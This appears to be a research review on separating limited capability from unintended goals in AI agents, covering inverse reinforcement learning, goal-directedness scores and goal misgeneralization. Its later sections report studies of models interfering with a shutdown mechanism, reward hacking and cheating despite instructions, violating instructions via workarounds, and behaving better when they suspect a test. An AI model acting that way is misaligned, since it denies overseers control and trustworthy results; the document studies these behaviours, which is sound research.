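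More surprisingly, a group of poor demonstrators can reveal the goal if each is good at something different. The experiments used a grid of 400 cells with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one version each demonstrator knew how to use a single portal, so none came close to the best route overall. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward, where 0 means that the inferred reward makes it optimal:

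| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal only | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal only | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum entropy method, a standard noisy-choice approach, tends to assign high reward to whatever the demonstrators do most often. Most of them missed most of the shortcuts, so the method treated their shared ignorance as a preference, and adding more demonstrators of the same kind hardly helped. A similar problem appeared when a small language model was trained to judge arithmetic solutions, using five demonstrators that each knew one of five tools. With the maximum entropy method, the model preferred a correct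 solution to a nearly correct one only 32% of the time on average, worse than chance. With the demonstrators' limits declared, it did so 70% of the time.

The conclusion depends entirely on the declared limits, however. The method can exclude the true goal if even one limit is too strict, and it excludes very little if the limits are too loose. When the correct limits are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the results hold up. Even correct limits never exclude a constant reward, so the researchers choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline.

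*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) presents IRLEED, a method for estimating ability and goals together when nobody knows how able any of the demonstrators are. The method, which first appeared in 2024, gives each demonstrator a precision (its own value of b) and a bias (the difference between its perceived reward and a reward that all the demonstrators share). Low precision corresponds roughly to random error and a large bias to a different goal, so IRLEED comes close to automating the diagnosis.

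Many combinations of shared value and individual bias fit the data equally well. Suppose one demonstrator acts as if keeping the folder were worth 3 and another as if it were worth 5. The shared value could be 4, with biases of −1 and +1, or it could be 0, with biases of +3 and +5. Under the second reading, the demonstrators have no common goal. Beliaev and Pedarsani recognize that the data cannot rule this out, so the practical version of their method penalizes large biases. In this example, a penalty on squared biases selects 4, the average. Precision brings back the original trade-off, because behaviour depends only on the product of precision and perceived reward.

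Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore offer no guarantee that IRLEED finds the true reward, though it performed well in practice. In a grid world where flawed demonstrators visited one corner too often, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assigned that corner a high reward, and IRLEED removed most of the error. Across many such settings, the policies it learned did 30% better on average. But the penalty assumes that demonstrators' errors differ and roughly cancel out. If all the demonstrators had the same bias, the shared reward would include it as part of the goal. This is a serious weakness when the demonstrators are copies of one language model, or models that learned from similar data.

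Varying the experts' environment can help identify their reward where varying their expertise does not. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume experts that are optimal except for a known preference for randomness. They give an exact condition under which the behavior of two such experts with the same reward, but different environments or discount rates, determines that reward up to a constant. They also found that no number of experts is enough in the common situation where the reward may depend on something that evolves by itself, such as the weather or a stock market.

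The methods differ mainly in what the observer has to know beforehand:

| Source | What the observer knows about competence | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | How well the person pursues a known goal | The person adopts that goal, and competence carries over |
| Poiani and colleagues | One expert is optimal, and the others have known limits on their losses | All share one goal |
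| Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues | A limit on each demonstrator's loss | All share one goal, and no limit is too strict |
| Beliaev and Pedarsani | Nothing about any individual | The biases are small and differ between demonstrators |
| Rolland and colleagues | The exact amount of randomness | All share one goal, and their environments differ in the right way |

Most of these methods assume that the systems being compared share a goal, and that assumption is in doubt when an AI system misbehaves. The methods are safest for comparing versions of one system that we have independent reason to think share a goal, such as the same model run with different amounts of computation.

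### One system, measured on the parts and on the whole

For a single language model, the obvious comparison is between what it does on a whole task and what it can do on the parts. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this into a score. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

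GD = (actual − random) / (full use − random).

Each term is an average result on the task. "Actual" is what the model achieves, "random" is what random choices achieve, and "full use" is the best result a system with the model's capabilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the model uses its full capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the testers underestimated those capabilities.

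In one of the tasks, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. When there are four blocks to choose from, two picked at random make a 15 cm tower on average, and the two tallest make a 17 cm tower on average. Suppose a model estimates heights well enough to average 17 cm if it fully used its ability, but its towers average 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. Now suppose a second model's towers also average 16 cm, but it estimates heights so badly that it could do no better. Its score is 1. Both models' towers have the same average height, so only the separate measurement of ability distinguishes the two models.

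This score differs from the ratio of values in the two-option model. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time at work and 95% in the test, when guessing would give 50%, has a score of (60 − 50)/(95 − 50), or 0.22, but a ratio of 0.138. The score compares results, so calculating it doesn't require a theory of how value affects errors, but it doesn't measure how much the system values anything.

#### The tasks and the simulation

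Everitt and colleagues used four tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

- Information gathering is the two-block tower. The model doesn't know the heights but can measure any block as often as it likes. The error in each reading has a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so a 9 cm block gives readings that are typically off by 0.9 cm. Averaging nine readings reduces this to 0.3 cm.
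- Cognitive effort gives the model the heights and asks it to divide all the blocks into two towers, making the lower one as high as possible.
- Plan and execute adds the job of building those towers. There is a 20% chance that a random action replaces the one the model chose, and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia appears in the reply.
- The combined task is the same again, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

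To estimate what full use of a model's capabilities would achieve, the researchers tested the component skills separately. For the two-block tower, they asked each model to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran a simulation that took the true heights from a real run, added one of the recorded errors to each, and chose the two blocks that now looked tallest. Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.0 and 7.5 cm high and the errors are −0.2, −0.5 and +0.3 cm. The estimates are 8.8, 7.5 and 7.8 cm, so the simulated model picks the first and third blocks and builds a 16.5 cm tower, when 17 cm was possible. The average over 10,000 such simulations is what a model with those errors should achieve if it takes as much care in the larger task.

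The other tasks work similarly but need more skills. The team recorded how many ways of dividing the blocks a model could list, how accurately it evaluated them, whether it could pick the best, and how faithfully it could build a given arrangement. The simulation then combined errors of each type. This requires some guesswork, such as assuming that the arrangements a model lists are a random selection. If a model tends to list good ones first, the simulation underestimates the model's ability, which makes the model's score too high.

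Random slips have little effect on the comparison because they lower both the actual result and the estimate of what the model would achieve by fully using its capability. A model that makes a random error in one measurement in twenty will do so in the separate test too. An actual result well below the estimate therefore needs an explanation other than a constant slip rate.

#### What the models did

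The team tested eight models in March and April 2025: three Gemini models from Google, three GPT models from OpenAI, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times with each number of blocks. The researchers left out reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's replies. All eight models are now far behind the best available, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

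No model clearly used its full abilities on the two tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall could be chance. The most direct evidence is that every model took fewer measurements per block when the heights were a step in a larger task than when finding a height was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, then built poor towers without taking any more.

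Taking fewer measurements isn't necessarily a failing. Someone who wants only the two tallest blocks can ignore one that is obviously short. In another run, the same Gemini model measured two promising blocks four times each and the other two once, and it built the best possible tower. But Everitt and colleagues point out that most models did not arrange the blocks optimally, so measuring less did hurt their results.

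The scores measured each model's performance relative to its separate skills. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they did about as well as those skills allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they did no better than other models on the full task, even though they could build a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was all they had to do.

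The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, except for the Gemini models, in a test where a tower collapsed and the model could either give up or rebuild it. Everitt and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the score measures a stable property of each model. That is plausible, but all the tasks involve blocks and have the same format, so a model that handles this format badly would also get consistently low scores.

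#### Two rival explanations

Long conversations can make language models less accurate, and the full tasks involved longer conversations than the separate tests. To check whether this caused the shortfall, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, asking for the height of the first block, then the second, and so on, and finally for the tower. This conversation was at least as long as the original task's, but the models generally did better than in the original task, and often about as well as in the separate tests. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in the long conversation on the combined task with four or more blocks, so its shortfall there may have come from bounded reasoning.

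The control rules out length as the usual explanation, but by asking for each height in turn, the researchers told the model what to do next and made each height an explicit goal. This help would also improve the results of a model that could measure carefully but didn't account for how much the final tower depended on its measurements.

The team also tried to change effort directly by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in the two-block task, or that its answer didn't matter. It built better towers when encouraged and worse ones when discouraged, especially with five blocks. If the model had just lacked the ability, encouragement should have done little. But even when encouraged, it stayed well below its estimated ability. The remaining gap may have a cause that a few words can't fix, or these words may just have been a weak intervention.

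### What a shortfall can mean

A low score means a model did less than its measured skills would allow. Everitt and colleagues discuss several reasons for this besides a lack of goal-directedness.

The model may be unable to combine its skills. Someone can be good at measuring and building and still not see that the building depends on careful measuring. The researchers read the models' logs and found that the general approach was nearly always right, but in three of the four tasks they first had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model comes up with may not be the best. Knowing when to apply a skill is arguably a skill too, and a simulation built from the separate tests leaves it out. A coding agent with this problem could recall which folder to spare when asked, and could tell which folders a command will reach, but wouldn't combine the two before running the command. This failure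 of competence would produce a low score.

A tester could measure this skill directly by asking the model, before it starts building, how many measurements it would need to be reasonably sure of the two tallest blocks. If it answers "about ten of each" and then takes one, it is less likely that it didn't know what the task required. If it answers "one of each", taking too few measurements looks like poor planning.

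A background goal is another possibility. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, both of which conflict with taking dozens of readings. A model that applies a small penalty to each extra step may stop measuring early for the same reason that an agent with a penalty on thinking stops searching. Here, though, the penalty was probably not part of the intended goal, because the prompt explicitly allowed unlimited measurements.

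The score can also be too high. The method assumes that a model puts at least as much effort into a short subtask as into the whole task. If the model cuts corners even when asked for a single height, the testers will underestimate its ability. In the tower example, suppose careless measuring in the separate test lowers the estimate of full use from 17 to 16.5 cm. The same 16 cm tower would then score 0.67 instead of 0.5. A model that held back equally everywhere could score 1. Everitt and colleagues argue that their results support the assumption, since otherwise the models would have shown no shortfall beyond what long conversations explain. The results do suggest that the models tried harder on the parts than on the whole, but the models may still have held back on the parts.

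The score is also sensitive to small errors when random choices and full use of the model's abilities give nearly the same result. If random choices give 15 cm and full use gives 15.4 cm, a result of 15.2 cm again scores 0.5, but an error of 0.2 cm would move the score to 0 or 1. Tasks are therefore more informative when the model's abilities make a large difference to the outcome.

### Judging an agent by what it appears to believe

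One can look inside an agent for the information it was acting on, instead of measuring its skills on separate tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes capability as a confounder, a hidden factor that can produce the same result as the one under study.

The researchers ran into this problem in pilot tests where language models looked for a goal in a maze partly hidden by fog. The models kept retracing their steps and heading for dead ends they had already seen, and more reasoning effort didn't help. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, did this. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models lacked ability or were only weakly pursuing the goal, so they removed the fog and showed the agent the whole maze.

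In the main experiments, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B moved through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. One would expect these results from an agent that pursues the goal and finds some grids harder than others.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe, a small network that reads information from a larger model's internal activity, to reconstruct the agent's picture of the grid. The resulting maps were blurry but located the agent and the goal to within about two cells on average. On average, 57.9% of the agent's bad moves would have been good ones if the decoded map had been correct. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of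 goal-directedness.

This is a promising way to separate beliefs from goals, but the figure probably overstates the evidence for it so far. Many cells in an open grid have two good moves out of four, so a wrong map will make some bad moves look good by luck. The probe can also make errors, which would be mistaken for the agent's. Overall, the agent's moves agreed with the best moves on the decoded map 82.5% of the time, and with the best moves on the true grid about 87% of the time. If the decoded map guided the agent, we would expect the opposite. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to reducing a blurry map to single positions for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions for each, the agreement rose above that for the true grid, but this also gives every move more chances to count as good.

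The decoded map explained the smallest share of bad moves, 37.4%, in the grids with the most walls, where the agent made the most mistakes. Limited planning could account for many of the other bad moves, since an agent can have an accurate map and still fail to find the way through it. Editing the internal activity also did not confirm that the agent relied on the information the probe read. The agent's choices changed only when the researchers altered all layers of the network together at certain positions, not when they altered a single layer at the positions the probe used.

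Limited ability explains the errors in another experiment less well. The team placed a key in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so it was almost certainly able to do the task. Yet it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. An agent indifferent to keys should do so about half the time.

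Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt didn't fully override this. The association could act as a minor goal of collecting keys, or as a false belief that the key might be needed. The false belief is somewhat less likely because the prompt explained what keys and doors do, and the agent could see that there was no door. An experimenter could test the two explanations by moving the key further from the shortest route and by stating in the prompt that no door exists. An agent that values keys for themselves should make detours up to a fairly consistent length, while one that picks them up just in case should stop once it is told there is no door.

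## Testing for a different goal pursued well

If a system has an ability it doesn't use, that doesn't show what other goal it is pursuing, or whether it is pursuing any goal at all. Anyone who suspects a rival goal needs separate evidence for it, and should name the goal before seeing the results, because it is always possible to find a goal that fits the behaviour afterwards. They should then find cases where the rival and intended goals call for different actions, and check that the system is still competent in those cases.

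The long session with a small folder is such a case for the coding agent. But if the agent is also mangling file paths by that point, we can learn little about its goal from the test.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first experiments of this kind on trained agents. One agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

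The researchers counted two kinds of failure. If the agent died or got stuck, they counted a capability failure. If it missed the coin but reached the end of the level, it was still capable but had pursued a different goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. The trained agents missed the coin less often than this baseline, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. So the coin influenced them somewhat, and "move right" describes their behaviour only approximately.

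"Move to the wall" would describe the agent's behavior about as well as "move right", because every level ended in a wall. To separate these two goals, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there or come back, but this one kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

This experiment also exposed a mismatch between the agent's actor, which chooses actions, and its critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor kept going. Someone who had inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

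In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the line first. An agent wandering at random would reach each object about equally often, so this one clearly had a preference. Whether the preference was wrong depends on whether the designers wanted yellow things or lines, and nothing in training showed which.

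Some agents pursue an unintended goal and also make mistakes in pursuing it. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen. The agent seems to have pursued an unintended goal and also misunderstood what it was looking at.

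### Did the agent see the coin?

Poor perception could also explain the CoinRun result. Langosco and colleagues say that the agent "might not recognize the coin" when it is somewhere new. An agent with the intended goal of reaching the coin could still fail to find it if the agent recognizes coins only next to a wall.

The critic's estimates barely changed when a coin was visible, even at the end of the level, where the coin had always been in training. This is some evidence that the problem isn't only recognizing coins in unfamiliar places. If it were, a coin in the familiar place should have changed the estimates. However, the critic doesn't choose the actions, and the wall experiment shows that its estimates are a poor guide to what the actor will do.

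A more direct test would make the coin easier to notice without changing its value, like the sign in the two-reward example. If the agent collected the coin once it flashed, it had probably failed to notice the coin before, although flashing might also attract an agent with no interest in coins. Testing the agent with a flashing rock would help check for that.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. So this kind of network can learn to find coins anywhere from few examples. But these agents were trained differently from the start, so their success doesn't show that the original agent could recognize a moved coin. To test that, someone would have to train the original agent further and see how little training it needed to find moved coins.

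The question may have no clear answer for this agent. When the coin is always at the end, the agent has no reason to learn to see or value it separately. A designer may not need to decide between the two explanations, because varying the coin's position in training addresses both. The distinction matters more for a system that clearly recognizes the object in other contexts.

### Agents and devices

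Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for goal misgeneralization, based on earlier work by Orseau and co-authors. It compares two kinds of explanation for a run. Either an agent was heading for some goal, or a "device" was following a fixed rule that links each observation to an action, such as "turn left at a wall". For a run τ, the two probabilities are

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over goals R,

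p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices d.

Here η is the prior weight of each goal or device. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the system earns little of the intended reward and its runs are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

The researchers calculated these probabilities for runs in a grid of 20 × 20 squares, where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. In the middle two columns, a lower number means a better fit:

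| Type of run | Agent: −log p | Device: −log p | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, reached | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, system goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, system wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal and start moved, goal reached | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Only the capability failure looks more like a device, by odds of about 14 to 1. This is the intended result, but the researchers had scripted the runs to be clear examples of each type, and failures in trained systems won't always be so clear. In the scripted capability failure, for instance, the script moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed a memorized path, which it then followed to the goal.

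A more serious limitation for diagnosis is that the test has no category for bounded reasoning. Both explanations allow for random errors, so a few of them shouldn't change the result. But suppose the intended goal is behind a U-shaped wall. An agent that looks only two steps ahead goes down and then across towards the goal, and gets stuck inside the U. It has taken the shortest path to the square where it stopped. Reaching that square is one of the goals on the list, so the test would probably classify the agent as competently pursuing the wrong goal.

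Moving the wall wouldn't necessarily correct this. The agent would get stuck somewhere else, but the test scores each run separately and could explain each one with a different goal. One could add a third explanation, in which the agent pursues the intended goal R* with an unknown budget b:

p_bounded(τ) = Σ p(τ | R*, b) P(b), summed over budgets b.

One would then score all the runs together and require each explanation to use the same goal in every run. A two-step budget would fit the runs at every wall position, while no single wrong square would.

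Even the original test is hard to use outside small grids. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing sensible weights for the possible goals is difficult, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the environment grows.

### Could it have achieved the intended goal?

Under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, a system can count as misgeneralizing its goal even if it couldn't have achieved the intended one. Shah, Varma and colleagues exclude such cases. They also look for examples in which the system behaves well in training and badly in the new setting, visibly keeps its capabilities there, and scores nearly optimally on some non-trivial task other than the intended one.

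The main example in "Goal Misgeneralization" (Shah et al., 2022) shows both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each time. In training, an expert bot visits them in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent found its way around the obstacles and followed the bot to one wrong sphere after another. It lost points each time and could observe the loss.

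The second failure was worse. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the anti-expert had a large negative score. This supports the worry that a wrong goal does more harm when an agent pursues it competently.

It is less clear that this agent could have achieved the intended goal. To succeed with the anti-expert, it would have had to stop following, try different orders and learn from the points it lost. Shah, Varma and colleagues list two capabilities for it, crossing the terrain and imitating another agent, and neither is enough to find the right order. If a little extra training would make the agent explore, it meets their definition. If it would have to learn to explore almost from scratch, it is imitating because that is all it can do, and its failure is partly a lack of capability.

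In another example, Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where it earns points for apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. The training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around. In test games of 200 steps, the agent usually destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. As a baseline, agents trained on games of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields about as often as a random agent once the monsters were gone. The first agent's extra shields are therefore unlikely to be accidental. It did shift somewhat towards apples, so the researchers place its goal somewhere between collecting shields only when they are useful and always preferring them to apples.

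Bounded reasoning is a stronger rival explanation in Shah, Varma and colleagues' tree-chopping example. An agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. It learns to chop well, cuts down nearly everything, and then gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns to leave some trees standing. The paper treats "chop as fast as possible" as the misgeneralized goal. But an agent that wanted to chop as many trees as possible in the long run, and hadn't yet learned how slowly they grow back, would make the same mistake. Someone could test this by training an agent that predicts regrowth separately, then correcting only those predictions. If the agent then spared some trees, ignorance of regrowth would be the better explanation.

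### When the instruction may have been misunderstood

Language models get their goals partly from instructions, so they can also fail by misinterpreting a request and competently doing the wrong task. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, so the computer always asked for their values first. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

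Shah, Varma and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering. The model could also have inferred from ten consistent examples that the user wanted a question every time. The prompt's instruction to give the value once all the variables were known counts against this reading, but the examples seemed to conflict with that instruction.

If a misunderstanding caused the failure, clearer instructions should prevent it. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise treats ambiguity as a reasonable explanation for the behaviour if a clarification stops it.

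The best-known use of this test concerns shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. The models may have had a goal of preserving themselves, but *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such incidents, describes a 2025 follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who concluded instead that the models were unsure whether finishing the maths problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more.

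In their version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed the shutdown immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no advance instruction about shutdowns. They counted any other response as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its work. The model complied 84% of the time when they told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, and every time when they said that this took priority over every other instruction. It still complied every time when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Under the original instructions, it also complied every time when the shutdown came only after it had finished the task.

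The last two results are strong evidence against a robust goal of self-preservation. A model with that goal should resist more when it faces permanent deletion, and should resist whether or not it has finished its maths. This is a good test because it specifies the rival goal and varies the conditions that should show whether the model has it.

The results are less clear evidence that the model had misunderstood, because a clarification can change how much weight a model gives an instruction as well as how it interprets it. Suppose a model values finishing the task at 5, following a mild instruction to allow shutdown at 4, and following an emphatic one at 10. It would resist after the mild instruction and comply after the emphatic one, even though it understood both perfectly. It would also comply with the mild instruction once it had finished the task.

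The larger study gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. If the models had only been unsure about priorities, we would expect putting the instruction in the system prompt to help. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking the same model, in a fresh session, which instruction takes priority under the original wording. If it consistently answers "allow the shutdown", confusion is a less likely explanation for its behaviour.

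A clarification that fails to stop the behaviour can also be misleading. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an experiment in which models had to use a particular tool for a currency calculation, but the tool failed to return a number. Depending on the model, between 65% and 100% of eligible runs involved a major violation of the instruction, including 16 out of 20 for Gemini 3. In one version of the experiment, no change to the prompt stopped the violations entirely. But a commenter on *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* who replicated it with a newer model pointed out that this version's prompt told the model to use the tool to generate code, but didn't say that the tool also had to run it, so part of the supposed violation was arguably correct. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the behaviour disappeared when the instructions explained what to do if the tool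 didn't work, so the earlier clarifications had apparently not resolved the actual ambiguity.

### Did the model know what the user wanted?

Researchers can also test for a misunderstanding by asking the model what the user intended. This would have been impossible with most older agents. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of an agent that exploited the scoring in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent had no general knowledge of racing or of what people wanted from the game, so it couldn't have known it was doing anything wrong.

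METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. In one case, METR showed o3 its own plan for cheating and asked whether the plan was consistent with the user's intention. All 10 answers were no. On some other tasks where it had cheated, though, o3 reliably responded that it had done what the user wanted.

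METR then tried clearer instructions on one task, with 20 runs for each wording. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference; o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the task would help scientists with real research. Unlike the shutdown results, these results are hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

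METR concludes that the model understands what users want and seems misaligned with it. The evidence for this is good on the tasks where o3 said no, but the model answered the question after producing the plan, so the knowledge may not have influenced the plan. It is also unclear whether o3 could have done well on these tasks honestly. METR suggests that the difficulty of the second set of tasks may partly explain the higher rate of cheating. A model that can't achieve the intended goal, knows it, and cheats to get a high score has both a capability problem and a goal problem. It could still have admitted failure, which requires very little ability.

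Two of METR's other cases are even harder to classify. One task allowed models to use only a small set of operations, and they often used forbidden ones. METR excluded the task because the models might have forgotten the rule or broken it to get a better score. In another task, o3 often wrongly assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking, since the model had probably learned the habit in training. That would make the behavior an incompetent attempt at an unintended goal.

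Later studies also found that models can recognize what they should not do. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), models distinguished legitimate shortcuts, such as reusing a tool, from illegitimate ones, such as faking a result, in all 14 conversations about the subject. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested agents in 40 scenarios that put them under pressure to reach a performance target, and the models often judged their own actions unethical afterwards.

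But a model that knows an action would normally be wrong may still misunderstand what it is doing in a particular case. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* examined Gemini's reasoning in three tests, including that benchmark. Gemini behaved better than usual when it thought a scenario was a trap or a safety test, and worse when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. The researchers note that this is only an association, so the belief may not have caused the behaviour. If it did, part of the failure came from a mistaken belief about the situation.

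One of these tests also addresses the worry that honest success is out of reach. Gemini had to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 with 15 guesses. After each wrong guess, it was told whether the number was higher or lower, but this reply was wrong 30% of the time. Each reply carries about 0.12 bits of information, so 15 of them provide less than 2 of the 10 bits needed to identify the number, and an honest attempt will usually fail. Gemini was asked in the prompt to act "in the spirit it was intended" and not to cheat, and in one version it could also give up by submitting −1 with an explanation.

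Gemini cheated somewhat less when it was allowed to give up, but it still frequently looked up the answer or got around the puzzle in some other way. Neither an ambiguous request nor a lack of mathematical ability explains this well, because the instructions clearly ruled out cheating and giving up was an easy, honest option. Gemini may still have interpreted the task as a test of whether it could get around the puzzle. An experimenter could make that explanation less plausible by describing a practical use for the result.

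### Predictions about named motives

In the strongest tests from 2026, researchers work out in advance what behavior each of several possible motives would lead to. *Model Incrimination* applies this approach in six environments, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarizes one of its cases. In that case, researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, a small coding job that included committing a file. Existing errors elsewhere in the code blocked the commit. The model was supposed to fix all of these errors, but in 13% of runs it found a workaround that violated its instructions.

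The researchers suspected that the model was avoiding effort. If so, it should use the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had instead thought that it wasn't supposed to fix the errors, it should sometimes have said so when asked what someone else should do in that position, but it never did. The researchers concluded that the model had a real disposition to avoid work.

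The second result is good evidence against a misunderstanding. The first also fits bounded reasoning, because a model that loses track during long repairs would use the workaround more often when there was more to repair. To separate bounded reasoning from a different goal, one could block the workaround and see whether the model can fix all the errors. If it does so reliably, the job was within its limits. Even then, a small penalty for each repair could be part of the model's goal or part of how it plans, as with the effort of thinking.

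The researchers also tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how widely someone would review its work, and only a narrow review would miss the workaround. A model with something to hide should choose the narrow review more often after cheating, but this one didn't. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence of innocence. The model might have suspected a test, failed to see that a narrow review would miss the workaround, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

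The researchers drew a more doubtful conclusion from a different intervention. Kimi had to use a set of practice problems to improve a prompt for solving maths problems in general, and it often wrote the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the researchers made it state after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. They took this as evidence that poor judgement, rather than a desire for a high score, had caused the behaviour. But a model that wanted a high score might also stop when it had to report on itself, because the question suggests that someone is watching. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers could have the model answer the question privately in some runs and tell it in others that someone will read its answers.

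Sometimes no single rival goal explains the behavior. In *Why did my model do that?*, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a fundraising email to investors, and found a document showing that the main client of the company used the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority. It disclosed its concerns in the email in 65% of runs, but never when the researchers replaced the document's disturbing content with something ordinary. Removing only the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of removing any other single concern. Removing several concerns together reduced it to about 3%.

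An agent moved only by ethics should be at least as willing to inform a regulator or a reporter as an investor. The researchers varied who would receive the email while keeping its content the same:

| Recipient | Runs in which the model disclosed its concerns |
|---|---|
| Company's board | 88% |
| Reporter | 29% |
| Regulator | 23% |
| Landlords | 11% |

Disclosure rates follow the recipient's financial stake in the company better than their ability to stop the surveillance. So the model was apparently responding to several things at once, and a tester who considered only ethical concern would have found strong support for it but made poor predictions about regulators. Some influences appeared only after the researchers removed stronger ones. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first, but it reduced disclosure once they had removed several other concerns.

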